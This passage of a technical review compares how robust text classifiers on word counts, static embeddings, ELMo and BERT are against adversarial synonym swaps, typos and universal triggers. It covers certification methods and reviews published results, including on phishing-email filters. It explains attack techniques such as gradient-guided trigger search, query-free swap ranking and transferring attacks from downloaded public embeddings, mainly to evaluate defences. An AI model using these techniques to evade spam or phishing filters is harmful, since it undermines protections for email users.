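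When an embedding averages word vectors, the distance it moves can also grow in proportion to the number of swapped words, rather than to the square root of that number. Every swap changes the same 300 or so numbers, so an attacker can pick replacements that push the average in the same direction. Four swaps can then move it four times as far as one.

### When a small movement changes the label

Suppose a linear classifier on the TF-IDF vectors calls a review negative if its score is below zero. Its weight is −6 for "dull" but only −1 for "dreary", which appeared less often in its training data. Replacing "dull" with "dreary" raises the score by (6 × 3.00 − 1 × 4.61)/100, or 0.13. A review with a score of −0.50 stays negative at −0.37, while one with a score of −0.10 rises to +0.03 and becomes positive. The vector moves by 0.055 in both cases, but only the second review started close enough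 to zero for the swap to change its label.

When a word changes, a linear classifier's score changes by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance the embedding moves. Multiplying an embedding by 100 and dividing the weights by 100 makes every movement 100 times larger but changes no predictions. Comparing how far two embeddings move therefore doesn't show which is more robust unless we also account for the classifier's weights and margins.

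Opposites with nearby embeddings are a problem for the same reason. In the example, "dull" and "thrilling" are 0.77 apart before averaging, and "dull" and "dreary" are 0.63 apart. A linear classifier needs large weights to give "dull" and "thrilling" very different scores over such a short distance. Swapping "dull" for "dreary" could then change the score by up to 82% as much as swapping "dull" for "thrilling", if both swaps move the embedding in the same direction.

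Neural networks have curved boundaries between classes, so the margin is harder to find. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define the maximal safe radius as the distance from a text's vectors to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Computing it exactly is impractical for real networks, so they compute upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, they search for word swaps that change the label, since the radius can't be larger than the distance to a successful swap. For the lower limit, they enclose the network's curved functions between straight lines and find a distance within which the label can't change. They divide the results by the largest distance possible in the embedding, so a value above 1 means that any word can replace the original without changing the label. They found words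 that could be replaced this way in some IMDB reviews, using a convolutional network and a small embedding learned along with the classifier.

On SST film-review sentences, the average lower limit fell steeply as the vectors got longer:

| Embedding | 5 numbers | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with the classifier | 0.278 | 0.141 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| GloVe | – | – | – | 0.007 | 0.002 |
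| GloVe trained on Twitter | – | – | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that embeddings with more dimensions are less robust. That may be right, but a lower limit on robustness can also fall because the method for calculating it gets looser. On a data set of news texts, the search found a harmful one-word swap for 96.5% of words with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and 89.7% with 100-dimensional vectors, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion.

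Which embedding was more robust also depended on the data. On IMDB reviews, the search found a harmful swap for 6.0% of words with a 50-dimensional embedding the network had learned itself, and for 39.7% with GloVe. On AG News, it found one for 50.0% of words with the learned embedding and 22.4% with GloVe. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that an embedding learned for sentiment separates positive words from negative ones, whereas GloVe puts "good" near "bad". Counter-fitting the vectors raised the lower limit by up to a factor of two for short vectors and helped less for long ones.

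The search allowed thousands of nearby words per position, filtered only by grammar, so many of its swaps were not synonyms. In one positive review, it replaced "many" with "worst". The percentages therefore overstate what an attacker restricted to synonyms could do.

### Checking every permitted swap

A certificate for a text proves that no combination of permitted word replacements changes a correct prediction. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight replacements per word, taken from counter-fitted vectors, which gave the median IMDB review 10^31 possible versions. They used interval bound propagation to cover all these versions without testing each one. This method replaces each number in the network with a range that is guaranteed to contain it for every permitted version of the text.

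Take the two-word text "dull film" with invented vectors of two numbers:

| Position | Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | dreary | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | boring | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | film | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | movie | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The method draws the smallest box around each position's words. At position 1, the first number lies between −0.9 and −0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. At position 2, the ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 and −0.1 to 0. Averaging the two positions gives −0.4 to −0.2 for the first number and 0 to 0.15 for the second. Suppose the classifier's score is three times the first number plus twice the second, and a negative score means a negative review. The score can't exceed 3 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.15, or −0.3, so the method certifies all six versions of the text as negative without testing them one by one.

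The drawback is that the boxes also contain points that are not words. The upper corner of the second box, (0.2, 0), is neither "film" nor "movie". The highest score of any real version is −0.4, for "dreary movie". If the classifier added 0.35 to every score, all six versions would still score below zero, but the limit would be +0.05 and the certificate would fail, so a text without a certificate may still be safe.

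When a classifier's score is a sum of separate contributions from each word, as it is for a linear classifier on averaged vectors or plain TF-IDF, taking the worst replacement at each position gives the exact worst case, so interval bounds are unnecessary. This doesn't work for layers that combine words in more complicated ways, so interval methods push the ranges through each layer in turn. For a product of two ranges, such as in the gates of a recurrent network, they compute the four products of the end points and keep the smallest and largest. For the maximum of an attention weight, they assume that the word's own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible.

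Networks trained in the ordinary way are almost impossible to certify like this, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to minimise a mix of the usual loss and the worst loss that the ranges allow. They also added a learned layer that rearranges the GloVe vectors before the boxes are drawn, so that sets of synonyms fit their boxes better. When they removed this layer or drew the boxes before it, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set, so the closeness of synonyms in GloVe was evidently not enough.

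On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the genetic attack give a lower and an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy:

| Network on GloVe vectors | Certified, ordinary training | Under attack, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Under attack, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | 0.8% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.1% | 7.9% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
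| Recurrent | 0.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the robustly trained networks, the upper and lower limits on accuracy under attack are within two points of each other, so a better search over the same replacements could not do much more damage. Robust training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a model that sums word vectors reached 72.7% certified accuracy and a network with attention reached 72.4%.

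Giving all synonyms the same vector would make swaps harmless, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that if every word shares a vector with its neighbours, and they with theirs, 19,122 of 50,000 words end up with one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Certifying BERT by voting

Interval methods don't work on BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for it, because the ranges these methods compute grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer only doubled a range's width, BERT's 12 layers would widen it about 4,000 times. Another obstacle is that BERT splits some words into several tokens, while interval methods assume one vector per word.

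*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which doesn't require examining the inside of the model. The method makes many copies of the text, replaces every word in each copy with a random choice from a set of related words, classifies each copy, and predicts the most common label. When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the set for that position changes. If the old and new sets overlap heavily, most of the random copies could have come from either text, so the votes can't change much.

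For each word, let q be the smallest share of its set that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

1 − (product of q over all the words)

The prediction is certified if the winning label leads by more than twice this limit, since the attack could lower that label's share and raise the runner-up's at the same time. Suppose that in a 100-word review two words have q = 0.9 and the rest have q = 1. The product is 0.81, the limit is 0.19, and a lead of more than 0.38 is enough. With ten such words, the limit is 0.65 and the lead would have to exceed 1.30, which is impossible.

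The method therefore needs nearly every word to have the same set as its synonyms. Ye and colleagues achieve this by grouping words connected by chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, each word's set is the whole group, and q is 1. In larger groups, each word's set is its 100 nearest members. Larger sets overlap more but scramble the text more. With a limit of 20 words, a convolutional network on IMDB had 88.47% clean accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy. With 100 words, the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%, and with 1,000 they were 67.54% and 65.13%.

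The best certified accuracies that Ye and colleagues report on IMDB, with all words open to attack, are:

| Pipeline | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, word vectors | Intervals, as in Jia and colleagues | 79.74% |
| Convolutional, word vectors | Voting | 81.16% |
| Convolutional, characters | Voting | 82.03% |
| BERT, only the top layer trained | Voting | 87.35% |

A second interval method, published by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues in 2019, scored 78.74% in the same comparison. Jia and colleagues' interval method scored 79.74% there and 74.2% in its original paper, so a change of set-up moved the figure by more than five points. Changing the dataset had an even larger effect. On Amazon reviews, the two interval methods certified 14.00% and 12.36% of texts, and voting certified 24.92%.

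Voting certifies the result of the vote, not BERT itself, and does so with a stated statistical confidence because the number of random copies is finite. It also multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. But it needs only the model's outputs, so it could in principle also be applied to a classifier built on a large language model's embeddings.

The random replacements can also reduce accuracy on clean text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it gained robustness, and attributes the drop to synonym chains connecting unrelated words. Its own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB texts and 90.58% of Yelp texts, which it reports as 7.2 and 6.8 percentage points above the next best method. But its IMDB figure is well below the 87.35% in the SAFER paper, so the two papers must have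 tested under different conditions.

A certificate covers only the word replacements in its own table. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), a BERT classifier defended with SAFER had 93.5% clean accuracy but 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler. This is probably because TextFooler accepts replacements with a cosine similarity above 0.7, while SAFER's table required 0.8.

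### Growth bounds for networks on GloVe

The newest methods for convolutional and recurrent networks limit how steeply the output can change. Bouri and Saoud compute a growth bound matrix M, where M_ij is the largest rate at which output i can change with input value j. If a word swap changes each input value j by δ_j, output i changes by at most the sum over j of M_ij × |δ_j|. For a convolutional layer, each entry is the largest absolute filter weight that can apply to that input value. Recurrent networks need a longer calculation because their gates multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss to reduce the network's rates of change.

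*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalises curvature, which is how fast the slopes change, and adds a curvature term to the limit on the output. Since M already covers the steepest slope anywhere, this term can only make the limit wider, so any benefit has to come from how the penalty changes the trained network.

Both papers claim "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB and 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. These figures are accuracies under the particle swarm attack. Neither paper reports the share of texts for which its bound proves the prediction safe.

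The 2026 results also use a different denominator. Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the model first got right, which is how a network with 63.3% clean accuracy can have 90.7% under attack. The rows for the older methods repeat the figures from the 2025 paper, which appear to count all texts. Multiplying the 2026 figures by clean accuracy puts them on the same basis:

| Network and data | 2025 method, clean | 2025 method, under attack | 2026 method, clean | 2026 method, as printed | 2026 method, all texts |
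|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | about 73% |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | about 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | about 57% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | about 60% |

On this reading, the 2025 method is better in all four rows, and the reported gain of up to 23.4 points disappears. The 2025 method looks like the best current choice for GloVe-based networks when clean accuracy matters. Its advantage over interval training under attack depends on the network and the attack. On IMDB, the convolutional network kept 76.3% accuracy under PWWS with the 2025 method and 75.9% with interval training, but its clean accuracy was 90.2% with the 2025 method and 81.7% with interval training. Anyone who needs a proof of robustness for each text still has to use intervals or voting.

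Recurrent networks are harder to certify than convolutional ones because a 200-word review takes 200 steps, and any looseness in the ranges can build up at each step. The curvature method does not work for networks built from ReLU units, a common choice, because their curvature is zero almost everywhere.

### Most random swaps do no harm

When an attacker may change only a few words, testing every combination is feasible. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for ordinary models without any defence. They allowed up to five synonyms per word, taken from HowNet and filtered by vector similarity. The table gives the share of sampled texts that withstood every possible set of swaps of each size:

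| Data | Pipeline | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | GloVe, recurrent | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Full reviews (IMDB) | GloVe, recurrent | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| Full reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | GloVe, recurrent | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
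| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

BERT did better on film reviews and worse on sentence pairs, so even an exhaustive test gives no fixed ranking of the two. These results are exact but slow to compute. Certifying one IMDB review against three swaps took an average of 6,448 seconds with BERT, and certifying against four was infeasible.

To test larger changes, Yang and colleagues sampled 5,000 random rewordings of each text, with up to a quarter of the words changed, and measured how many the model classified correctly. BERT classified more than nine in ten rewordings correctly for 90.66% of IMDB reviews and 90.97% of film-review sentences. The recurrent network did so for 79.22% of the film-review sentences. But their attack, using the same synonyms, made BERT misclassify 89.9% of the IMDB reviews it had originally classified correctly, changing an average of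 only 4.52 words.

The two findings are consistent because a text can be reworded in so many ways. If a review has 10^30 possible versions and one in a million fools the model, 10^24 versions still fool it, and a guided search needs to find only one. Noise from ordinary users will almost never produce one of these versions.

A review that passes the nine-in-ten mark can still be vulnerable to an attacker who only tries random rewordings. If 10% of those rewordings fool the model, an attacker who tries 22 of them has about a 90% chance of finding one that works.

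## Results for word counts, word2vec, GloVe, fastText and ELMo

### Word counts and DistilBERT on phishing emails

In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) compared word counts with a transformer. They merged six public collections into 82,255 emails, 51.9% of them phishing, and held back a fifth for testing. The word-count classifier was a logistic regression on TF-IDF vectors of up to 20,000 single words and word pairs. The transformer was DistilBERT, fine-tuned on 50,000 of the training emails. They then tested both on 275 emails altered by attacks, 163 phishing and 112 legitimate.

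| Share classified correctly | TF-IDF | DistilBERT | Always answering "phishing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails | 98.59% | 99.04% | 51.9% |
| All altered emails | 64.00% | 63.64% | 59.3% |
| Altered phishing emails | 87.12% | 90.80% | 100% |
| Altered legitimate emails | 30.36% | 24.11% | 0% |

The two classifiers' results on the altered emails differ by only one email, which is far too little to rank them. In this test, both also did little better than labelling every email as phishing, which would get 163 of the 275 right, compared with 176 for TF-IDF.

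The altered emails came from *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection Models* (Gholampour and Verma, 2023), which used TextFooler, PWWS and BAE to swap words and DeepWordBug to change letters. This was a transferred attack because none of the four methods queried the 2026 classifiers, and a direct attack would probably do more damage. The overall score combines all four methods, so the effect of synonyms can't be separated from the effect of misspellings.

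Most of the errors were false alarms. TF-IDF classified 78 of the 112 legitimate emails as phishing, and DistilBERT classified 85 of them as phishing, possibly because odd synonyms and misspellings are common in real spam, so altering a legitimate email makes it look like spam. Since people who send legitimate emails don't run TextFooler on them, the relevant figure for a phishing filter is the share of phishing emails missed. It rose from 1.27% to 12.88% for TF-IDF and from 1.22% to 9.20% for DistilBERT. These increases are serious, but much smaller than the 35-point fall in accuracy.

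Some of the fall may also be unrelated to the alterations. Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not test the classifiers on the original versions of the 275 emails, and a filter often does worse on emails from a new source. On 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails from the same 2023 study, TF-IDF caught 85.04% and DistilBERT 88.98%.

Of the 275 altered emails, both classifiers were wrong on 75, only TF-IDF was wrong on 24, and only DistilBERT was wrong on 25. Ahmed and Pourmoafi suggest combining the two, but even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would be right on only 200 emails (72.7%).

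Other tests of count-based classifiers provide little evidence about synonym attacks. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) trained classical classifiers on TF-IDF and other features, using emails up to 2014, and reported 94.26% accuracy on a later set. Labelling every email in that set legitimate would score 83.3%. The system corrects spelling and splits words that have run together before computing the vectors, so "apayment" becomes "a payment". Kulal and colleagues tested it with four attacks from the TextAttack library and describe the models as resilient. This cleaning should help against changed letters, but it should leave a correctly spelled word such as "dreary" unchanged. The 2025 poster *Adversarial Attacks Analysis of a Phishing Email Detection System* covers five classical classifiers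 and lists only character-level attacks from TextAttack, plus one custom attack.

### "BoW" often means GloVe

Many robustness papers include a model called "BoW", which is often a network on GloVe vectors rather than a classifier on word counts. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses pre-trained GloVe vectors followed by one hidden layer in its bag-of-words, convolutional and recurrent models. The "BoW" model that Jia and colleagues certified is also a network on GloVe vectors, and appears in the earlier table of certified accuracies as the averaged-vector network.

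Unlike word counts, averaged GloVe vectors place a synonym near the original word. If a paper uses "BoW" to mean averaged GloVe vectors, its finding that BoW is more robust than a convolutional network is therefore not evidence about the robustness of TF-IDF.

Zhang and colleagues attacked five models on SST-2 film-review sentences. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Genetic attack | BAE | One swap in a nearby sentence |
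|---|---|---|---|
| "BoW" on GloVe | 57.0% | 69.7% | 99.7% |
| Convolutional on GloVe | 62.0% | 71.0% | 99.8% |
| Recurrent on GloVe | 60.0% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Small transformer | 73.0% | 74.3% | 98.0% |
| BERT | 41.0% | 61.5% | 98.7% |

The three GloVe models are within five points of each other under the genetic attack and within three under BAE. The genetic attack ran on 100 sentences, so a five-point difference is only five sentences.

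The last column comes from a test that Zhang and colleagues designed. They pick a pair of synonyms, one of which occurs in a test sentence, and change up to six other words so that the sentence still reads naturally but may mean something else. The attack succeeds if swapping the two synonyms in the new sentence flips the predicted label. One test sentence compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". A "BoW" model trained to resist synonym swaps classified it as negative with either "bad" or "unhealthy". After "grease" was changed to "musicals", the model's prediction was 60% negative with "bad" and 67% positive with "unhealthy".

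For that robustly trained model, the search found such a sentence near 88.4% of the test sentences. So a good score on a fixed test set may not carry over to sentences that differ by one or two words. The 88.4% figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the "synonyms" change the meaning. Human judges gave the same sentiment before and after the swap for only 71% of the new sentences Zhang and colleagues sampled, compared with 85% of the originals.

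### Synonym attacks reused across 63 models

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) has the broadest comparison of static vectors. It covers 63 models, 60 of which pair one of ten networks with one of six kinds of input. Four of the networks are convolutional, with one, two, four or six layers, and six are recurrent, of two types with one, two or four layers each. The inputs are word vectors that started out random, GloVe, word2vec, fastText, characters and ELMo. The other three models are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another relative of BERT).

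The researchers attacked each model with PWWS and the genetic attack, on 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 from MR. Both attacks could replace words only with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. To find which differences between two models stop an attack from transferring, the researchers then tested 500 of the texts that fooled each model on the other 62 models.

To measure this, they first trained each model twice with different random starting weights and counted how often texts that fooled one copy also fooled the other. They then changed one factor at a time and recorded how far the rate moved from this baseline. For example, if texts made to fool one copy also fool the other 90% of the time, and texts made to fool a different model fool that same copy 70% of the time, the gap is 20 points.

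| Factor changed | PWWS, AG News | PWWS, MR | Genetic, AG News | Genetic, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (words, characters or pieces) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Type of network | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The factors rank in the same order in all four columns. Changing how the text is split has two to three times the effect of replacing GloVe with word2vec. But under the genetic attack every gap is small, and the effects of embedding and depth differ by less than half a point, so the evidence for this ranking comes mainly from PWWS.

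The next table shows how often PWWS texts from AG News fooled models with each kind of input. The rows are the models the texts were made to fool, and the columns are the models tested on them.

| Made on | Random | GloVe | word2vec | fastText | Characters | ELMo | BERT types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7% | 38.9% | 44.5% | 43.4% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| GloVe | 48.1% | 50.3% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 21.9% | 33.6% | 17.4% |
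| word2vec | 47.3% | 41.3% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 31.6% | 16.5% |
| fastText | 48.1% | 44.2% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 22.2% | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Characters | 26.1% | 23.3% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 37.9% | 40.1% | 40.5% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT types | 34.8% | 32.9% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| **Average** | 41.5% | 38.4% | 41.3% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
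| **Average without own type** | 41% | 36% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 33% | 18% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models resist reused attacks better, even when only their word vectors are pre-trained. Their averages support this for ELMo and the BERT-type models, and weakly for GloVe. The averages don't support it for word2vec and fastText, which beat random vectors by just 0.2 and 0.3 points. A network that learned its word vectors only from the training texts did about as well as one that started from word2vec. The first network is also the closest in the table to a word-count classifier, because neither has any information about synonyms missing from the training texts.

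Adversarial texts made to fool one ELMo model also fooled other ELMo models 67.9% of the time, the highest figure in the table, but those made to fool other kinds of model fooled ELMo models only 33% of the time. ELMo's average doesn't show this difference. The ELMo classifiers all share one pre-trained network, which probably explains why they make the same mistakes. An attacker who knows that a filter uses ELMo could download ELMo, build a similar filter and test attacks on it.

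The character-based models' apparently strong result of 26.3% shows only that they make different mistakes from word-based models, not how they would do under direct attack. The rates also include texts that the tested model would have got wrong even unaltered, so a less accurate model looks slightly weaker than it is.

The differences are smaller under direct attacks. With PWWS on AG News, Yuan and colleagues report success rates of 64.1% for a recurrent network, 76.1% for a convolutional network and 33.2% for BERT. With the genetic attack on MR, the rates are 97.4%, 96.6% and 92.8%.

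They also built an attack that needs no queries at all. For a swap of word w for word v in texts with the correct label z, they used a group of six models and averaged the following quantity over the training texts x that contain w:

[g(x, z) − g(x′, z)] + Σ [g(x′, y) − g(x, y)], summed over the wrong labels y

where g is the group's score for a label and x′ is the text after the swap. A large value means that the swap usually lowers the score for the right label and raises the scores for wrong ones. The attacker sorts the swaps by this number and applies the best ones to any new text, changing at most 30% of its words. On AG News, this fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time on average, against 69.1% for PWWS, which used about 176 queries per text. On MR it was 87.7% against 92.0%.

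An even cruder version uses no model and only compares how strongly each word is associated with each label in the training set. It succeeded on 79.0% of MR texts and 39.6% of AG News texts. In the MR training data, "excruciating" appears only in negative reviews, while "harrowing" appears more often in positive ones. Replacing "excruciating" with "harrowing" in a negative review therefore shifts the prediction towards positive in any model that has learned these associations, whichever vectors it started from. On short reviews, much of the weakness comes from the training data, and changing the embedding won't remove that part.

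### Synonyms and typos in medical text

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, tested how well models using different embeddings find the names of chemicals and diseases in medical abstracts. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Averaged over four test sets and three kinds of alteration, general-purpose word2vec lost 59.6% of its F1 score, BERT 39.6% and ELMo 34.4%.

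Those averages combine two kinds of typo with one kind of synonym. One typo condition replaces a letter in each medical word with its neighbour on the keyboard, and the other swaps two adjacent letters. The synonym condition replaces names with related terms from a medical vocabulary, so "alpha-tocopherol" becomes "vitamin E". Calculating the losses separately from the published scores gives a different picture:

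| Embedding | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Synonyms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, general | 71.2% | 72.0% | 35.7% | 59.6% |
| BERT, general | 49.6% | 37.7% | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| ELMo, general | 31.0% | 41.0% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| word2vec, medical | 73.7% | 72.9% | 32.9% | 59.8% |
| BioBERT, medical | 38.8% | 33.3% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| BioELMo, medical | 16.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% | 26.4% |

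The 25-point gap between general word2vec and ELMo falls to less than five points when only synonym attacks are counted. Word2vec does so badly on typos because it has no vector for a misspelled word. The typo conditions also changed 33% to 38% of the words and symbols, compared with 5% to 11% for synonyms. In these averages, ELMo lost less than BERT in both the general and medical versions, although Araujo and colleagues conclude that BERT-based models are generally the best prepared.

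The loss depended much more on the data than on the embedding. On one set of chemical names, the three general-purpose embeddings lost 17% to 22% of their score when names were replaced with synonyms. On disease names in the same abstracts, they lost 53% to 59%, and BERT did worst. Synonyms for chemicals often contain the original word ("morphine" becomes "morphine sulfate"), while "arrhythmia" becomes "heart conduction disorder", which shares no words with it.

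The replacements in this test did not depend on the model's answers, so the test measures how well a model handles unfamiliar names but gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who picks the most damaging one. Training on altered texts recovered almost all of the lost performance. Medical word2vec scored 0.351 on disease synonyms after ordinary training and 0.787 after training that included synonyms, about the same as its 0.788 on unaltered text. Some of that recovery may come from memorizing synonyms, because the same tool chose them for both the training and the test texts.

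### fastText's advantage is on typos

fastText builds vectors from fragments of words, so it should cope better than word2vec with misspellings. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, confirm this and also show how narrow the advantage is. RETVec is their own embedding. It turns the first 16 characters of a word into binary numbers, and a small network compresses these into 256 numbers. They trained the network to give a word and a misspelled copy similar vectors.

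With random typos in half the words of AG News stories, fastText had 87.8% accuracy, averaged over three networks, compared with 89.9% for RETVec, 86.8% for whole-word lookup, 82.8% for SentencePiece and 80.6% for BPE. SentencePiece and BPE are subword tokenizers, which split rare words into pieces as BERT's tokenizer does.

They then ran three attacks from TextAttack that they class as character-level: TextBugger, DeepWordBug and one named after its author, Pruthi. The table shows the average accuracy under these attacks on 1,000 AG News stories:

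| Way of representing words | Small BERT trained from scratch | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| SentencePiece | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| BPE | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| fastText | 40.5% | 35.9% |
| RETVec | 51.7% | 52.2% |

With the small BERT, fastText beats both subword tokenizers by more than ten points. With the convolutional network it loses to BPE, and even whole words do slightly better. (For the recurrent network, the paper prints identical accuracies for TextBugger and DeepWordBug in every row, so one of those columns is probably a copying error.)

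None of these tests uses synonym attacks, and the fragments that help with typos don't help with most synonyms. In Yuan and colleagues' transfer table, where every change is a synonym, fastText did no better than word2vec or random vectors. There is still good reason to prefer fastText to word2vec when users or attackers misspell words. RETVec is even more robust to misspellings. When Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with it in a version of a Google spam filter, the filter caught 38% of the spam it had been missing, at the same rate of false alarms.

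### Trigger words, and when pre-trained vectors hurt

With full access to a model, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search for universal triggers, single strings that push any text towards the attacker's chosen label. They start with a filler such as "the the the" and compute the gradient ∇ of the loss with respect to each trigger word's vector e, averaged over a batch of texts. The loss is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen label. They then look for the word in the vocabulary whose vector e′ makes

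(e′ − e) · ∇

as small as possible, replace the old word with it, and repeat. One matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary, which makes the search fast.

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut a word2vec-based recurrent network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search for these words excluded sentiment words. Adding a single meaningless four-character string cut the accuracy of a network using ELMo, which reads characters, from 89.1% to 51.5%. The two additions differ in length, so the smaller drop doesn't show that ELMo is more robust.

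Triggers can also carry over between embeddings. Wallace and colleagues built one-word triggers on two GloVe-based networks for the sentence pairs in SNLI. For pairs whose second sentence follows from the first, adding "nobody" to the second sentence cut the accuracy of both GloVe networks from about 89% to below 0.2%. The accuracy of an ELMo-based network, which they had not used to build the triggers, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. The cause is again the training data, where a word like "nobody" is a strong hint that the sentences contradict each other. Transfer was erratic on a question-answering task. A trigger built on a GloVe model forced the attacker's chosen answer to "why" questions 31.6% of the time on that model and 49.7% on an ELMo model, but for "who" questions the rates were 48.3% and 4.2%.

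Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, used the same attack to compare embeddings. They froze the pre-trained vectors, put three different networks on top, and compared them with networks that had learned their vectors from the training texts alone. The table gives the success rates of three-word triggers:

| Data | Network | No pre-training | GloVe | fastText | BERT |
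|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Recurrent | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| SST-2 | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Yelp | Recurrent | 55% | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
| Yelp | Self-attention | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |
| AG News | Recurrent | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| AG News | Convolutional | 100% | 88% | 100% | 4% |
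| AG News | Self-attention | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine rows, the triggers succeeded 55% of the time without pre-training, 70% with GloVe, 75% with fastText and 15% with BERT. Most of the increase with GloVe and fastText comes from two rows, the self-attention networks on SST-2 and Yelp. Excluding those rows, the averages are 63% without pre-training, 62% with GloVe and 68% with fastText, so GloVe made almost no difference and fastText made the models slightly more vulnerable.

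This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose GloVe models were slightly more robust than those with random vectors, but the attacks are very different. PWWS may use only synonyms, and GloVe places many synonyms close together, which limits how far a swap can move the input. A trigger can be any word in the vocabulary. Pre-trained vectors arrange the whole vocabulary by how people use words, so a classifier that has learned which direction means "negative" will also react to thousands of words that never occurred in its training texts. When vectors are learned from the training texts alone, rare words stay close to their random starting points and affect the output less. Neither group tested this explanation, but it would account for pre-training helping slightly against PWWS and hurting against triggers.

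The set-ups also differ. Yuan and colleagues' averages come from reused texts, while the results in the table above come from direct attacks with access to the model's gradients. Yuan and colleagues also used the pre-trained vectors only as a starting point, whereas Li and colleagues kept them frozen.

Frozen public vectors such as GloVe and fastText are also weak because an attacker who guesses which ones a system uses can download them and build triggers that may work against that system. Li and colleagues measured a trigger's strength relative to one built for the tested model itself. On Yelp, triggers made for a recurrent network on fastText had a relative strength of 80% against a convolutional network and 42% against a self-attention network, both also on fastText, but at most 20% against networks on GloVe. On SST-2, triggers made for the fastText recurrent network worked almost as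 well on GloVe networks as on fastText ones.

### Retraining the vectors against synonyms

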